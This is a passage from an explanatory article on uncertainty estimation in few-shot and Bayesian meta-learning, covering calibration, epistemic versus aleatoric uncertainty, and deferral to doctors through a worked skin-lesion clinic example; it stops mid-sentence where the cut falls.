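# Uncertainty-aware few-shot learning for deferral and active labelling in medical diagnosis and other high-stakes settings

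## Few-shot learning and what a model can do when it is unsure

Few-shot learning builds a classifier for a new problem from a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary image classifier learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures of each class. A few-shot learner may get only one, five or ten, so it also relies on what it learned earlier from other problems. This is useful in medicine, where a reliable label can require a specialist's time or a biopsy, and any one hospital sees few cases of a rare disease. But so few examples are often not enough to determine which classifier is right. If a system measures this uncertainty, it can ask an expert for more labels or refer the patient to a doctor. Without that measurement, it gives no warning that a prediction may be wrong.

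The idea that a classifier may decline to answer is much older than few-shot learning. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) cites 1970 papers by Chow and by Hellman on classification with a "reject option". Chow's rule weighs the loss from refusing against the loss from a likely error. Few-shot learning researchers took up the question in earnest in 2018. *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Finn, Xu and Levine, 2018) gave few-shot medical image classification as a case where users must know whether to trust the classifier, and *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2018) named healthcare and self-driving cars. Although medicine was a motive, Finn, Xu and Levine ran their main experiments on synthetic curves and photographs of celebrities.

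### A clinic with ten images

Suppose a clinic buys a new scanner, and its doctors want software that can tell two skin conditions apart in the scanner's images. Condition A needs no treatment, but condition B does. So far the doctors have five confirmed images of each. Telling A from B on this scanner is one task. The ten labelled images are its support set, and the next patient's image, not yet diagnosed, is a query case. Researchers count labelled examples per class in "shots" and classes in "ways", so this is a 5-shot, 2-way task.

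Ten images are too few to train a neural network from scratch, because it would memorise them and perform poorly on new ones. Meta-learning instead trains a model on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning a new one. The tasks used in meta-training might be other pairs of conditions, from other scanners and hospitals, where labels are plentiful. Each round imitates the clinic's situation. The procedure picks a task, gives the model a small support set, and scores it on further cases from the same task. Training reduces the error on those further cases, so whole tasks serve as training examples, as single images do in ordinary learning. In meta-testing, the model gets a support set and further cases from tasks that meta-training never used, including the clinic's. Meta-learning assumes that the new task shares structure with the old ones. If the new scanner produces images unlike any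 in meta-training, what the model learned there may mislead it.

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the method that Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed, looks for a good starting point. Write $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_i$ for its loss on task $i$. For each meta-training task MAML takes a step of gradient descent on the support set,

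$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. It then measures how well the adapted parameters $\theta'_i$ do on fresh cases from task $i$, adds up that loss over tasks, and shifts $\theta$ to reduce the sum. This outer update differentiates through the inner step, so $\theta$ settles where a little ordinary training brings a large improvement. At the clinic only the inner step remains: start from $\theta$, take one or a few gradient steps on the ten images, and use the result.

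Prototypical networks do without any gradient steps at the clinic. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, meta-train a network $f$ that turns each image into a point in space, with images of the same class close together. The average of the five A points is the prototype $c_A$, and the average of the five B points is $c_B$. A query image $x$ then gets a probability for each class from its distance $d$ to the prototypes:

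$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f(x), c_k))}{\sum_{k'} \exp(-d(f(x), c_{k'}))}.$$

If the new image lies at distance 2 from $c_A$ and 3 from $c_B$, the formula gives class A a probability of 73%. On miniImageNet, a small benchmark of everyday photographs, the method's 5-way accuracy in 2017 was 49.4% with one image per class and 68.2% with five. The formula ignores the number of support images, so a prototype from five images and one from five hundred give the same 73% if they are at the same point.

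Someone building the clinic's classifier today would more likely start from a large model pretrained on millions of images, often paired with text, rather than on few-shot tasks. The way to adapt it that takes the least compute is to freeze it, run the ten images through it, and fit a small linear classifier to the resulting features. Training a small set of added parameters inside the network, while leaving the rest unchanged, takes more compute. If the model accepts both images and text, the clinic can also put the ten labelled images in the prompt and ask about the eleventh, which changes no parameters. The 2017 MAML paper already made the argument behind the first method, that changing mainly the top layer can be enough when the internal features suit many tasks.

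### Many classifiers fit the same ten images

All these methods turn ten images and some earlier experience into one classifier. Suppose the five B images all show a dark lesion with a ragged border, and the five A images all show a pale lesion with a smooth border. A classifier that relies on colour alone gets all ten right, and so does one that relies on the border alone. If the next patient has a dark lesion with a smooth border, the two classifiers give opposite answers, and nothing in the support set shows which is right.

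Finn and colleagues (2018) call this task ambiguity and created it deliberately in one experiment. They took five positive examples that shared three attributes, such as wearing a hat, and five negative examples from a set of celebrity portraits. The true rule used only two of the three attributes, so three different rules fitted the ten pictures equally well. Standard MAML captured exactly one of these rules each time, while PLATIPUS, a probabilistic version of MAML, captured nearly two on average. MAML's 89% accuracy was measured on the one rule it captured, so accuracy alone would not have shown that it missed the other two.

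Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same situation with an older notion, the version space, which is the set of all classifiers that agree with every training example. If all of these classifiers give a query the same label, that label is safe. Otherwise, more than one label remains possible. This assumes that the training labels are noise-free and that the true rule is among the candidates. In their illustration, the queries are points in a plane, and each classifier is a rectangle that labels points inside it positive and points outside it negative. The training examples settle two of three query points when the rectangles must be upright, but none when they may also tilt. More flexible classifiers therefore leave more uncertainty, and neural networks are very flexible. Meta-training and pretraining reduce some of this uncertainty because they make some rules more plausible than others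 before the model sees any of the clinic's images.

A single fitted classifier does not show this uncertainty. Training returns one of the classifiers that fit, and its confidence is calculated as if it were the right one. For the dark, smooth lesion, the doctor would see "B, 95%" if that classifier relied on colour, but "A, 95%" if it relied on the border. Kim and colleagues describe the problem in Bayesian terms. The ten images leave a distribution of possible parameters, and MAML replaces it with a single point.

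Averaging over the classifiers that fit the examples represents the uncertainty better, giving the dark, smooth lesion a 50% chance of being B. But the average doesn't show whether more data would reduce that uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. Someone who knows the coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias will both give heads a probability of one half, but a few more tosses would teach only the second person about the bias.

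### Doubt that data removes and doubt that stays

Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that more labelled data would remove, such as doubt over whether colour or border is the true sign of B. Aleatoric uncertainty is doubt that remains however much data the clinic labels, because the image itself is ambiguous: some A lesions and some B lesions look the same on this scanner. The usual way to separate the two uses entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out a probability is, which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (fifty-fifty). Take $M$ classifiers that fit the support set, with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for a query and average $\bar p$. Then

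$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term is the doubt that each classifier has on its own, and the epistemic term comes from their disagreement. With invented numbers for three patients at the clinic:

| Query image | Chance of B, by colour | Chance of B, by border | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
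|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale, smooth border | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Dark, smooth border | 95% | 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Mid-toned, blurred border | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The dark lesion and the blurred one have the same average and the same total, for opposite reasons.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than it looks in the table, partly because it depends on what the clinic measures. Two conditions that overlap in a photograph may be easy to distinguish once a second measurement is added, and *JUCAL* (2026) likewise describes adding features as a practical way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The drawback when labels are scarce is that extra features make a model harder to fit and so raise epistemic uncertainty, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out.

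More labelled data does not always reduce a model's uncertainty. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which every training example comes from one region, the query lies in another, and a hidden fact determines the answer only in the query's region. No amount of further data from the first region reduces the uncertainty, but one label from the query's region removes it. The clinic would be in a similar position if its ten images all came from adults, the next patient was a child, and B looked different in children. Labelling images from another thousand adults would not help. Labelling patients at random would not help much either if children were rare. Young shows that $n$ random labels achieve almost nothing when the informative cases make up much less than $1/n$ of those coming in. If the clinic could label only twenty patients and one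 in every two hundred was a child, it would have to select children for labelling deliberately.

With only ten images, the epistemic term can also be a very poor estimate of how much uncertainty further data would eventually remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) identifies this weakness for small samples in general. Young proves that independently trained copies of a meta-learned predictor can converge on the same answer, so that their disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty is unchanged. Agreement among classifiers is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

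### Whether 80% means 80%

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as follows, with $\hat Y$ for the predicted label, $\hat P$ for the confidence attached to it and $Y$ for the true label:

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

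Of a hundred predictions at 80% confidence, eighty should be right. Since no finite sample can check every value of $p$, the usual measure sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compares averages. This is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|,$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf is their mean confidence. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions that fall into three bins:

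| Confidence bin | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of about 0.104; a perfectly calibrated model would score 0. Most of the error comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident and where a clinic would be most inclined to let the software decide. With so few cases, a single prediction can change the ECE substantially. If one more of the three predictions in the top bin had been wrong, the ECE would have roughly doubled, to about 0.22.

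A low ECE does not make a classifier useful either. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that always predicts the most common class and uses that class's frequency as its confidence. If 70% of the clinic's patients have A, software that outputs "A, 70%" for every image has an ECE of 0, but it misses every case of B and does not indicate which patients a doctor should look at.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were more accurate than older, shallower ones but much more overconfident. One cause they suggest is that a network can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident, even after it has classified all its training cases correctly. This is especially relevant to few-shot learning because a large network can quickly fit ten images perfectly. The finding no longer holds for neural networks in general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*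 (2021) found some newer families both accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, though that setting is very different from training on ten images from a new scanner.

### Deciding, asking for a label, deferring

When a new image comes in, the system can make the decision, request a label from an expert for this or another image to learn from, or defer by handing the decision to a human. A single confidence score cannot guide all three choices equally well.

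To decide, the system needs to know the probability of each condition, calibrated for this task and this scanner, and how bad each mistake would be. The source of the uncertainty may not matter if the system has to answer now. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, so it depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose missing a B is ten times as bad as treating an A by mistake. At a 50% chance of B, the best action is to treat, with an expected loss of 0.5 on a scale where one needless treatment counts as 1. At a 9% chance, the two actions are about equally bad, and the expected loss is about 0.9. This clinic's hard cases are therefore the ones near 9%, and entropy would select the wrong patients because it peaks at 50%.

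Deciding which images to label requires an estimate of how much uncertainty each label would remove. Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't measure this, because the dark lesion and the blurred one both get 50%. Confirmed diagnoses for a few dark lesions with smooth borders would show the clinic whether to trust colour or border, and would improve its answers for every later patient with such a lesion. Labels for more blurred lesions would mostly confirm that blurred lesions are hard to diagnose. Active labelling therefore ranks unlabelled images by an acquisition score, usually an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Requesting a label does not by itself help the current patient, who may still need a doctor before the label arrives.

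Both kinds of doubt matter for deferral, since a wrong answer harms the patient whatever its cause. Guo and colleagues describe a simple rule: pass control to human doctors whenever a diagnosis network's confidence is low. This requires confidence scores that separate likely errors from likely successes, which the "A, 70%" software lacks despite its perfect ECE. The rule also ignores whether the doctor would do better. Handing over the dark lesion makes sense if she knows from experience that border matters more than colour. With the blurred lesion, she may do no better than the software from the same picture, but she can order a biopsy. The clinic therefore needs an estimate of her error rate on such cases as well as the model's, and ten labelled images contain no information about hers.

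## Bayesian meta-learning and its uncertainty estimates

To measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement, the clinic needs several classifiers that all fit its ten images. Ordinary MAML returns only one, but Bayesian meta-learning produces several. It learns from many earlier tasks which parameters are plausible for a new task, and the support set then narrows that range without reducing it to a single point. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2018 and 2022 and tested them mainly on small networks and everyday photographs, so the accuracy figures are out of date, though some of the ideas are still in use.

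### Shared parameters and task parameters

The model has two levels. Shared parameters $\theta$ describe what all tasks have in common, and each task $i$ has its own parameters $\phi_i$, which come from a distribution $p(\phi_i \mid \theta)$. This distribution is the prior: it describes which classifiers are plausible before anyone has labelled an image for the new task. Once the clinic has its support set $D_i$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior,

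$$p(\phi_i \mid D_i, \theta) \propto p(D_i \mid \phi_i)\, p(\phi_i \mid \theta),$$

where $p(D_i \mid \phi_i)$ is the probability that the classifier $\phi_i$ gives to the ten labels. A classifier keeps a high weight if it explains the labels and was plausible to begin with. The prediction for a query case $x$ is an average over classifiers with these weights:

$$p(y \mid x, D_i, \theta) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi_i)\, p(\phi_i \mid D_i, \theta)\, d\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \phi_i^{(m)}).$$

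The sum on the right uses $M$ classifiers drawn from the posterior. If colour and border explain the clinic's images equally well and the prior favours neither, about half of these classifiers rely on colour and the rest on border.

A complete Bayesian treatment would also average over $\theta$, but many methods don't. *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (Ravi and Beatson, 2019) uses a single value of $\theta$ because meta-training contains far more tasks than any one task contains images, which should leave little uncertainty about what the tasks share.

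The methods differ in how they approximate the integral, which cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. MAML replaces the posterior with a single classifier. Finn and colleagues give this a Bayesian interpretation, in which a fixed number of gradient steps from $\theta$ finds the most probable $\phi_i$ under a prior that penalises distance from $\theta$. This interpretation is exact when the likelihood is Gaussian in the parameters and approximate for a neural network.

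### How PLATIPUS draws several classifiers

PLATIPUS makes the starting point random. Meta-training gives every weight an average initial value, collected in $\mu_\theta$, and a variance, collected in $\sigma^2_\theta$. At the clinic the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from $\mu_\theta$ and take a gradient step on the ten images, with a learned step size $\gamma_p$ for each weight.
2. Add Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2_\theta$. The result is one starting point $\theta$.
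3. From $\theta$, take the usual MAML gradient steps on the ten images. The result is one classifier $\phi$.
4. Go back to step 2, draw fresh noise, and repeat until there are enough classifiers.

With $D$ for the support set and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, this amounts to

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta - \gamma_p \nabla \mathcal{L}(\mu_\theta, D),\ \sigma^2_\theta\big), \qquad \phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta, D).$$

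The classifiers can settle on different solutions even though the noise is bell-shaped, because gradient descent can lead from two nearby starting points to different rules, such as one based on colour and one based on border. In a test where every task was either a straight line or a sine curve, every function that PLATIPUS sampled was a line or a sine curve, not a blend of the two.

Meta-training has to find out how much noise is right. It can do so because it has labels for further cases $Q$ from each task, which the clinic lacks. Let $q(\theta \mid Q)$ be a second distribution over starting points, centred one gradient step from $\mu_\theta$ in the direction that reduces the loss on $Q$, with its own learned variance. Write $\phi_\theta$ for the classifier that results from starting at $\theta$ and adapting to $D$. Jensen's inequality then gives a lower bound on the quantity that training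 would like to raise, the probability of the right labels for $Q$:

$$\log \int p(Q \mid \phi_\theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[\log p(Q \mid \phi_\theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta \mid Q)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. PLATIPUS maximises the right-hand side. The expectation is higher when the starting points lead to good predictions on $Q$. The KL term penalises $q$ for placing probability on starting points that are unlikely under $p(\theta \mid D)$, which depends on the support set alone. Training can lower this penalty by increasing $\sigma^2_\theta$ until $p(\theta \mid D)$ covers the starting points that are likely given the extra labels. After meta-training, $q$ is no longer needed, and the clinic draws starting points from $p(\theta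 \mid D)$.

### What the celebrity-portrait test measured

The ambiguous test on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, shows how much of this method is necessary. Finn and colleagues trained on rules that each combined two of 25 attributes, then tested on ten attributes not used in training. For each of 100 test tasks, all with three equally good rules, they drew 15 classifiers and matched each one to the rule whose test images it explained best. A rule counted as found if at least one classifier matched it. They also ran a control that added noise to MAML's gradient steps without the variational training.

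| Method | Explanations found (of 3) | Accuracy | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.00 | 89.0% | 0.73 |
| MAML with added noise | 1.89 | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| PLATIPUS, KL weight 0.05 | 1.59 | 88.3% | 0.67 |
| PLATIPUS, KL weight 0.15 | 1.94 | 87.8% | 0.56 |

Noise alone produces almost as many explanations as PLATIPUS does. Variational training raises accuracy from 84.3% to 87.8% and lowers the negative log-likelihood, meaning it assigns more probability to the correct labels. A higher KL weight gives more varied classifiers but slightly lower accuracy.

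Even 1.94 is low, since fifteen draws would find 2.99 of the three rules on average if each draw were equally likely to use any of them. The count is also lenient, because fourteen classifiers that rely on one rule and a single classifier that relies on another score two. Calibration depends on whether the share of classifiers that rely on each rule matches the chance that the rule is right, which the count doesn't measure.

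Finn and colleagues themselves call their estimate of the posterior variance "relatively impoverished" and expect it to work less well when some tasks are more ambiguous than others, because $\sigma^2_\theta$ in step 2 is the same for every task. A support set that fits three rules gets the same noise as one that fits only one. The gradient steps that follow partly compensate by pulling the starting points together. In the test with lines and sine curves, where Finn and colleagues also used the spread to choose points for labelling, the sampled functions drew closer as the number of labelled points grew, even though meta-training had always used five. But a clinic cannot assume that the same amount of disagreement means the same amount of doubt on two different tasks.

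### Other places to put the randomness

Other methods keep the two-level idea but change which quantities vary. Several leave the network's image features fixed and place uncertainty only on its "head", the last part of the network, which turns features into a prediction.

| Family | What it treats as random | Work for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Particle methods | A fixed number of copies of the weights | Gradient steps on all copies jointly |
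| Amortised variational methods | Every weight, with its own mean and variance | Gradient steps on means and variances, then sampling |
| Neural processes | A summary of the support set, or only the output | One pass through a network, no gradient steps |
| Gaussian-process heads | The function from features to output | One matrix inversion |
| Discriminant heads | Each class's average and spread in feature space | A closed-form update |
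| Evidential heads | The class probabilities of the query case | One pass, no sampling |

**Particles.** Bayesian MAML keeps $M$ sets of parameters $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^M$, which Kim and colleagues call particles, and moves them together by a rule known as Stein variational gradient descent:

$$\phi^m \leftarrow \phi^m + \frac{\epsilon}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[k(\phi^j, \phi^m)\,\nabla_{\phi^j}\log p(\phi^j \mid D) + \nabla_{\phi^j} k(\phi^j, \phi^m)\Big].$$

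Here $k$ measures how close two particles are. The gradient of the log-probability pulls particles towards parameters that fit the support set, and the gradient of $k$ pushes them apart so they don't all reach the same solution. The method reduces to MAML when there is only one particle, but several particles can represent both a colour rule and a border rule, which a single Gaussian cannot.

Ravi and Beatson point out that memory use grows in proportion to the number of particles, and computation grows with the square of that number. For photographs, Kim and colleagues therefore gave each particle its own final layer and let all particles share one feature extractor. As a result, the particles can't represent uncertainty about the features. If the shared features leave out the border, no particle can use it, and the particles may agree only because they all lack that information. Ten particles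 also did slightly worse than five on miniImageNet, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the update rule is unstable.

The particles in Bayesian MAML can overfit to the tasks used in meta-training. To counter this, the method uses a "Chaser loss", which runs some extra steps on the adapted particles with the further labels included and uses the result as a target. Meta-training then adjusts the initial particles so that ordinary adaptation brings them closer to this target. With 10,000 meta-training tasks instead of 800,000, Bayesian MAML maintained its accuracy, while an ensemble of independent MAML models overfitted.

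**Amortised variational methods.** Ravi and Beatson give every weight a mean and a variance and adjust both to the support set. If $\lambda$ stands for all these means and variances, the clinic's computation starts at the prior's own values and takes a few gradient steps to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_D(\lambda) = -\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim q(\phi;\lambda)}\big[\log p(D \mid \phi)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi;\lambda)\,\|\,p(\phi \mid \theta)\big).$$

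The expectation measures how badly the sampled classifiers fit the ten images, and the KL term keeps them near the prior. "Amortised" means that one learned starting point serves all tasks, so the method doesn't have to store a mean and variance per weight for each task. Unlike PLATIPUS, it lets the variance depend on the support set. But it gives each weight an independent normal distribution, so it cannot easily represent two separate rules with no probability between them. To get good results in their few-shot experiments, Ravi and Beatson had to give the KL term less weight than the derivation prescribes, so the result is not quite the posterior of the stated model. In their own runs, accuracy on miniImageNet with one image per class was 45.0%, against 47.0% for MAML and 47.8% for PLATIPUS.

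Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, in *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference*, developed VAMPIRE in parallel with Ravi and Beatson's work. The two methods work similarly in the clinic, but VAMPIRE's meta-training loss covers only the query set, while Ravi and Beatson's also includes the support set. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) applies Ravi and Beatson's objective to language models with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a large network.

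**Neural processes.** A neural process uses an encoder network to turn each labelled example into a vector, then averages the vectors into a summary of the support set. A second network takes the summary and a query and returns a prediction. In the original version, the summary is random, and each draw gives one complete function. The conditional version omits the draw and outputs a spread for each query directly. Adapting to a task takes no gradient steps, and computing the summary takes time proportional to the number of examples. Tossou, Dura and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Deep Kernel Learning*, note that the conditional version lacks the mathematical guarantees of a stochastic process. The second network learns what spread to output from the meta-training tasks, and nothing forces the spread to widen on other tasks. In 2019 Ravi and Beatson remarked that nobody had yet shown neural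 processes to work on a benchmark as large as miniImageNet.

**Closed-form heads.** A Gaussian process gives its uncertainty by formula. Tossou and colleagues combine one with a neural network that they meta-train to produce features, and they apply it to drug discovery. One of their tasks is a protein, with a few molecules whose binding strength chemists have measured. Let $K$ hold the similarities among the support examples, $k_x$ the similarities between the query and each of them, $\mathbf{y}$ their measured values, and $\lambda$ the noise level. Then

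$$\text{mean}(x) = k_x^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{variance}(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} k_x.$$

With one support example, $k(x,x) = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a query whose similarity to the example is 0.9 has a variance of 0.26, while a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99. The inversion takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, so it is fast for ten examples but impractical for large datasets without approximations. The variance formula doesn't contain $\mathbf{y}$, so once the features and $\lambda$ are set, the variance depends on where the labelled examples lie and not on whether their labels conflict. The variance can also be too low if the features are wrong, for example if the network maps a child's lesion to the same point as an adult's and so treats the two as highly similar. Tossou and colleagues let the features depend on the support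 set, because they suspected that one fixed measure of similarity would not suit every task. They tested only regression, and classification needs a further approximation or has to treat class labels as numbers.

MetaQDA, a method from 2021, takes the corresponding approach to classification. It describes each class by an average and a covariance matrix in feature space, whereas a prototypical network uses only the average. MetaQDA meta-learns a prior over the average and covariance, then uses standard formulas to update it with the support set. A class with few examples keeps a wide distribution, so MetaQDA, unlike a prototypical network, takes the number of support images into account. Like a Gaussian process, it relies entirely on the features it receives.

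**Evidential heads.** Linghu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Evidential Learning for Few-Shot Classification*, avoid sampling altogether. For each class $k$ of $K$, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$. Setting $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ and $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, they take

$$\hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

as the probability of class $k$ and the overall uncertainty. With no evidence for A or B, each has a probability of 50% and $u = 1$. With 40 units for each, the probabilities are still 50% but $u$ falls to 0.02. In principle this separates the dark lesion from the blurred one. Linghu and colleagues also add evidence from a frozen pretrained network to that of the meta-trained one, as a prior.

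Because of the training loss, $u$ does not measure how much the model has yet to learn. The loss includes a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from zero evidence, and Linghu and colleagues show that for a case with a known label the optimum is $1/\lambda$ units of evidence for the right class. By the same algebra, if a case is ambiguous and class $k$ is correct with probability $p_k$, the loss is lowest at $\alpha_k = 1 + p_k/\lambda$, and the total evidence is again $1/\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.04$, one of the values they tried, a perfectly trained two-class model would give 25 units of evidence and $u = 0.07$ for every image, whether the support set had two examples or two hundred. Any variation in $u$ comes from the network falling short of the optimum, though it may still correlate with error.

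### How well calibrated they are

Few papers compare these methods under the same conditions. Ravi and Beatson tested MAML, PLATIPUS and their own method on the same tasks, and found their own better calibrated every time. On miniImageNet with one image per class, Linghu and colleagues report an ECE of 4.72% for PLATIPUS and 1.24% for Ravi and Beatson's method, both with a small four-layer network. The accuracies they list for both methods are those from Ravi and Beatson's runs, so the gap in ECE probably comes from the same experiment.

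Nguyen and colleagues re-tested these methods and got a different ranking. They trained MAML, PLATIPUS, Bayesian MAML, Ravi and Beatson's method and VAMPIRE with the same network and the same number of gradient updates, then tested them on all 15,504 five-class tasks that can be formed from miniImageNet's twenty test classes. VAMPIRE had the lowest ECE, and Ravi and Beatson's method did comparatively poorly. The researchers suggest that it overfits because it scores the support set during meta-training. GPU memory limited Bayesian MAML to eight particles, which may have hurt its performance. In both studies the researchers' own method performed best, and the disagreement suggests that tuning matters about as much as the choice of method.

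Linghu and colleagues trained the same two few-shot classifiers, Meta-Baseline and DeepEMD, with and without the evidential head, which allows a cleaner comparison. Both classifiers compare a query's features with those of the support images.

| Classifier and network | Test set | Images per class | ECE without | ECE with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Baseline, 4 layers | miniImageNet | 1 | 0.45% | 0.11% |
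| Meta-Baseline, 4 layers | miniImageNet | 5 | 14.69% | 3.59% |
| Meta-Baseline, 4 layers | tieredImageNet | 1 | 8.11% | 1.70% |
| Meta-Baseline, 4 layers | tieredImageNet | 5 | 25.32% | 16.21% |
| DeepEMD, 12 layers | miniImageNet | 5 | 2.19% | 2.03% |
| DeepEMD, 12 layers | tieredImageNet | 5 | 3.65% | 3.78% |
| DeepEMD, 12 layers | FC100 | 5 | 3.98% | 5.41% |

The gains were large for Meta-Baseline with the small network. For DeepEMD with five images per class, the ECE fell slightly on miniImageNet, rose slightly on tieredImageNet and rose more on FC100, a set of small and varied photographs. Without the pretrained network's evidence, the evidential loss also raised Meta-Baseline's ECE on tieredImageNet from 8.66% to 11.67% with a 12-layer network and one image per class. Using five images per class instead of one raised accuracy in all these experiments but made Meta-Baseline's calibration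 much worse. Linghu and colleagues also list MetaQDA's ECE as 33.56% with one image per class and 13.86% with five. Those numbers come from a different, larger network, so they don't show whether MetaQDA's head is worse than the others.

Low values in such tests can also hide calibration errors on individual tasks, because Ravi and Beatson pooled predictions from many tasks before computing the ECE. If a model is 80% confident on every case, but is right 60% of the time on half of its tasks and 100% of the time on the rest, its pooled ECE is zero even though its confidence is off by 20 percentage points on every task. A clinic has only one task, and the model may be overconfident on it. Ravi and Beatson's models also processed 15 query images per class together, and the size of this batch affected the results. A clinic that sees patients one at a time, mostly with condition A, cannot reproduce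 this setup.

### Why a learned prior can be confident and wrong

The prior makes learning from ten images possible, and it also creates the main danger. Consider a single weight that says how strongly a ragged border indicates condition B. Suppose that in the meta-training tasks this weight was always near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, because the border never mattered. On the clinic's task its true value is 2. Treat each of the ten images as a measurement of the weight with noise of standard deviation 1, and suppose they average exactly 2. For a prior with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, $n$ measurements with average $\bar y$ and noise variance $s^2$ give

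$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{\mu_0/\sigma_0^2 + n\bar y/s^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n/s^2}, \qquad \text{posterior variance} = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n/s^2}.$$

The posterior mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.095, so the true value lies 19 standard deviations from the mean. If the meta-training tasks had varied more, with a standard deviation of 1, the same images would have given a mean of 1.82 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and the true value would lie within one standard deviation of the mean. With the narrow prior, the clinic would need 100 images for its own data to count as much as the earlier tasks. The posterior variance does not depend on $\bar y$, so the model is no less certain when the images contradict the prior.

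Ravi and Beatson found priors this narrow in a real network. After meta-training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, many filters in the first layer had a prior standard deviation very close to zero, and the standard deviations were larger in later layers. They regard this as a strength because the model learns to share edge and texture filters across tasks and adapt only the later layers. This is an advantage while new images resemble the training images. If the clinic's scanner renders texture differently, the penalty for moving away from the prior keeps the first layer almost unchanged. Every classifier drawn from the posterior then has the same unsuitable filters, so the classifiers may agree on a wrong answer.

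The number of meta-training tasks is a misleading guide to how well $\theta$ is known for medical diagnosis. Ravi and Beatson fixed $\theta$ at one value because few-shot benchmarks can supply millions of tasks. But these tasks recombine 64 classes of photograph, so training on them can determine precisely what those classes share without teaching the model anything about skin lesions. Averaging over $\theta$ would not solve this, because the same tasks would make its distribution narrow too. Young proved that independently trained meta-learners can come to agree while the true uncertainty stays the same, which suggests a similar limit for ensembles.

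On medical data, a Bayesian meta-learner was better calibrated than a deterministic one, but still poorly calibrated. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) compares the two at predicting disease scores. Far from the observed points that the models could learn from, the deterministic version put nearly all its probability on a single score and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.64. The Bayesian version spread its probability more evenly and reduced the ECE to 0.39. Its confidence still differed from its accuracy by 39 percentage points on average, far too much for a rule that lets software decide whenever its confidence is high.

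## Uncertainty in large pretrained models adapted with a few examples

Most few-shot classifiers today start from a large pretrained model instead of a meta-trained one. The clinic can fit a small classifier to the model's image features, tune the text prompt of a model that handles images and words, or put the ten labelled examples in the model's input. In most cases, the resulting confidence score comes from a single fitted classifier, as it does with MAML.

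### A small classifier on frozen features

The frozen network turns an image into a list of numbers $z$, often several hundred of them. The clinic fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ to its ten images, and the probability of condition B for a new image is

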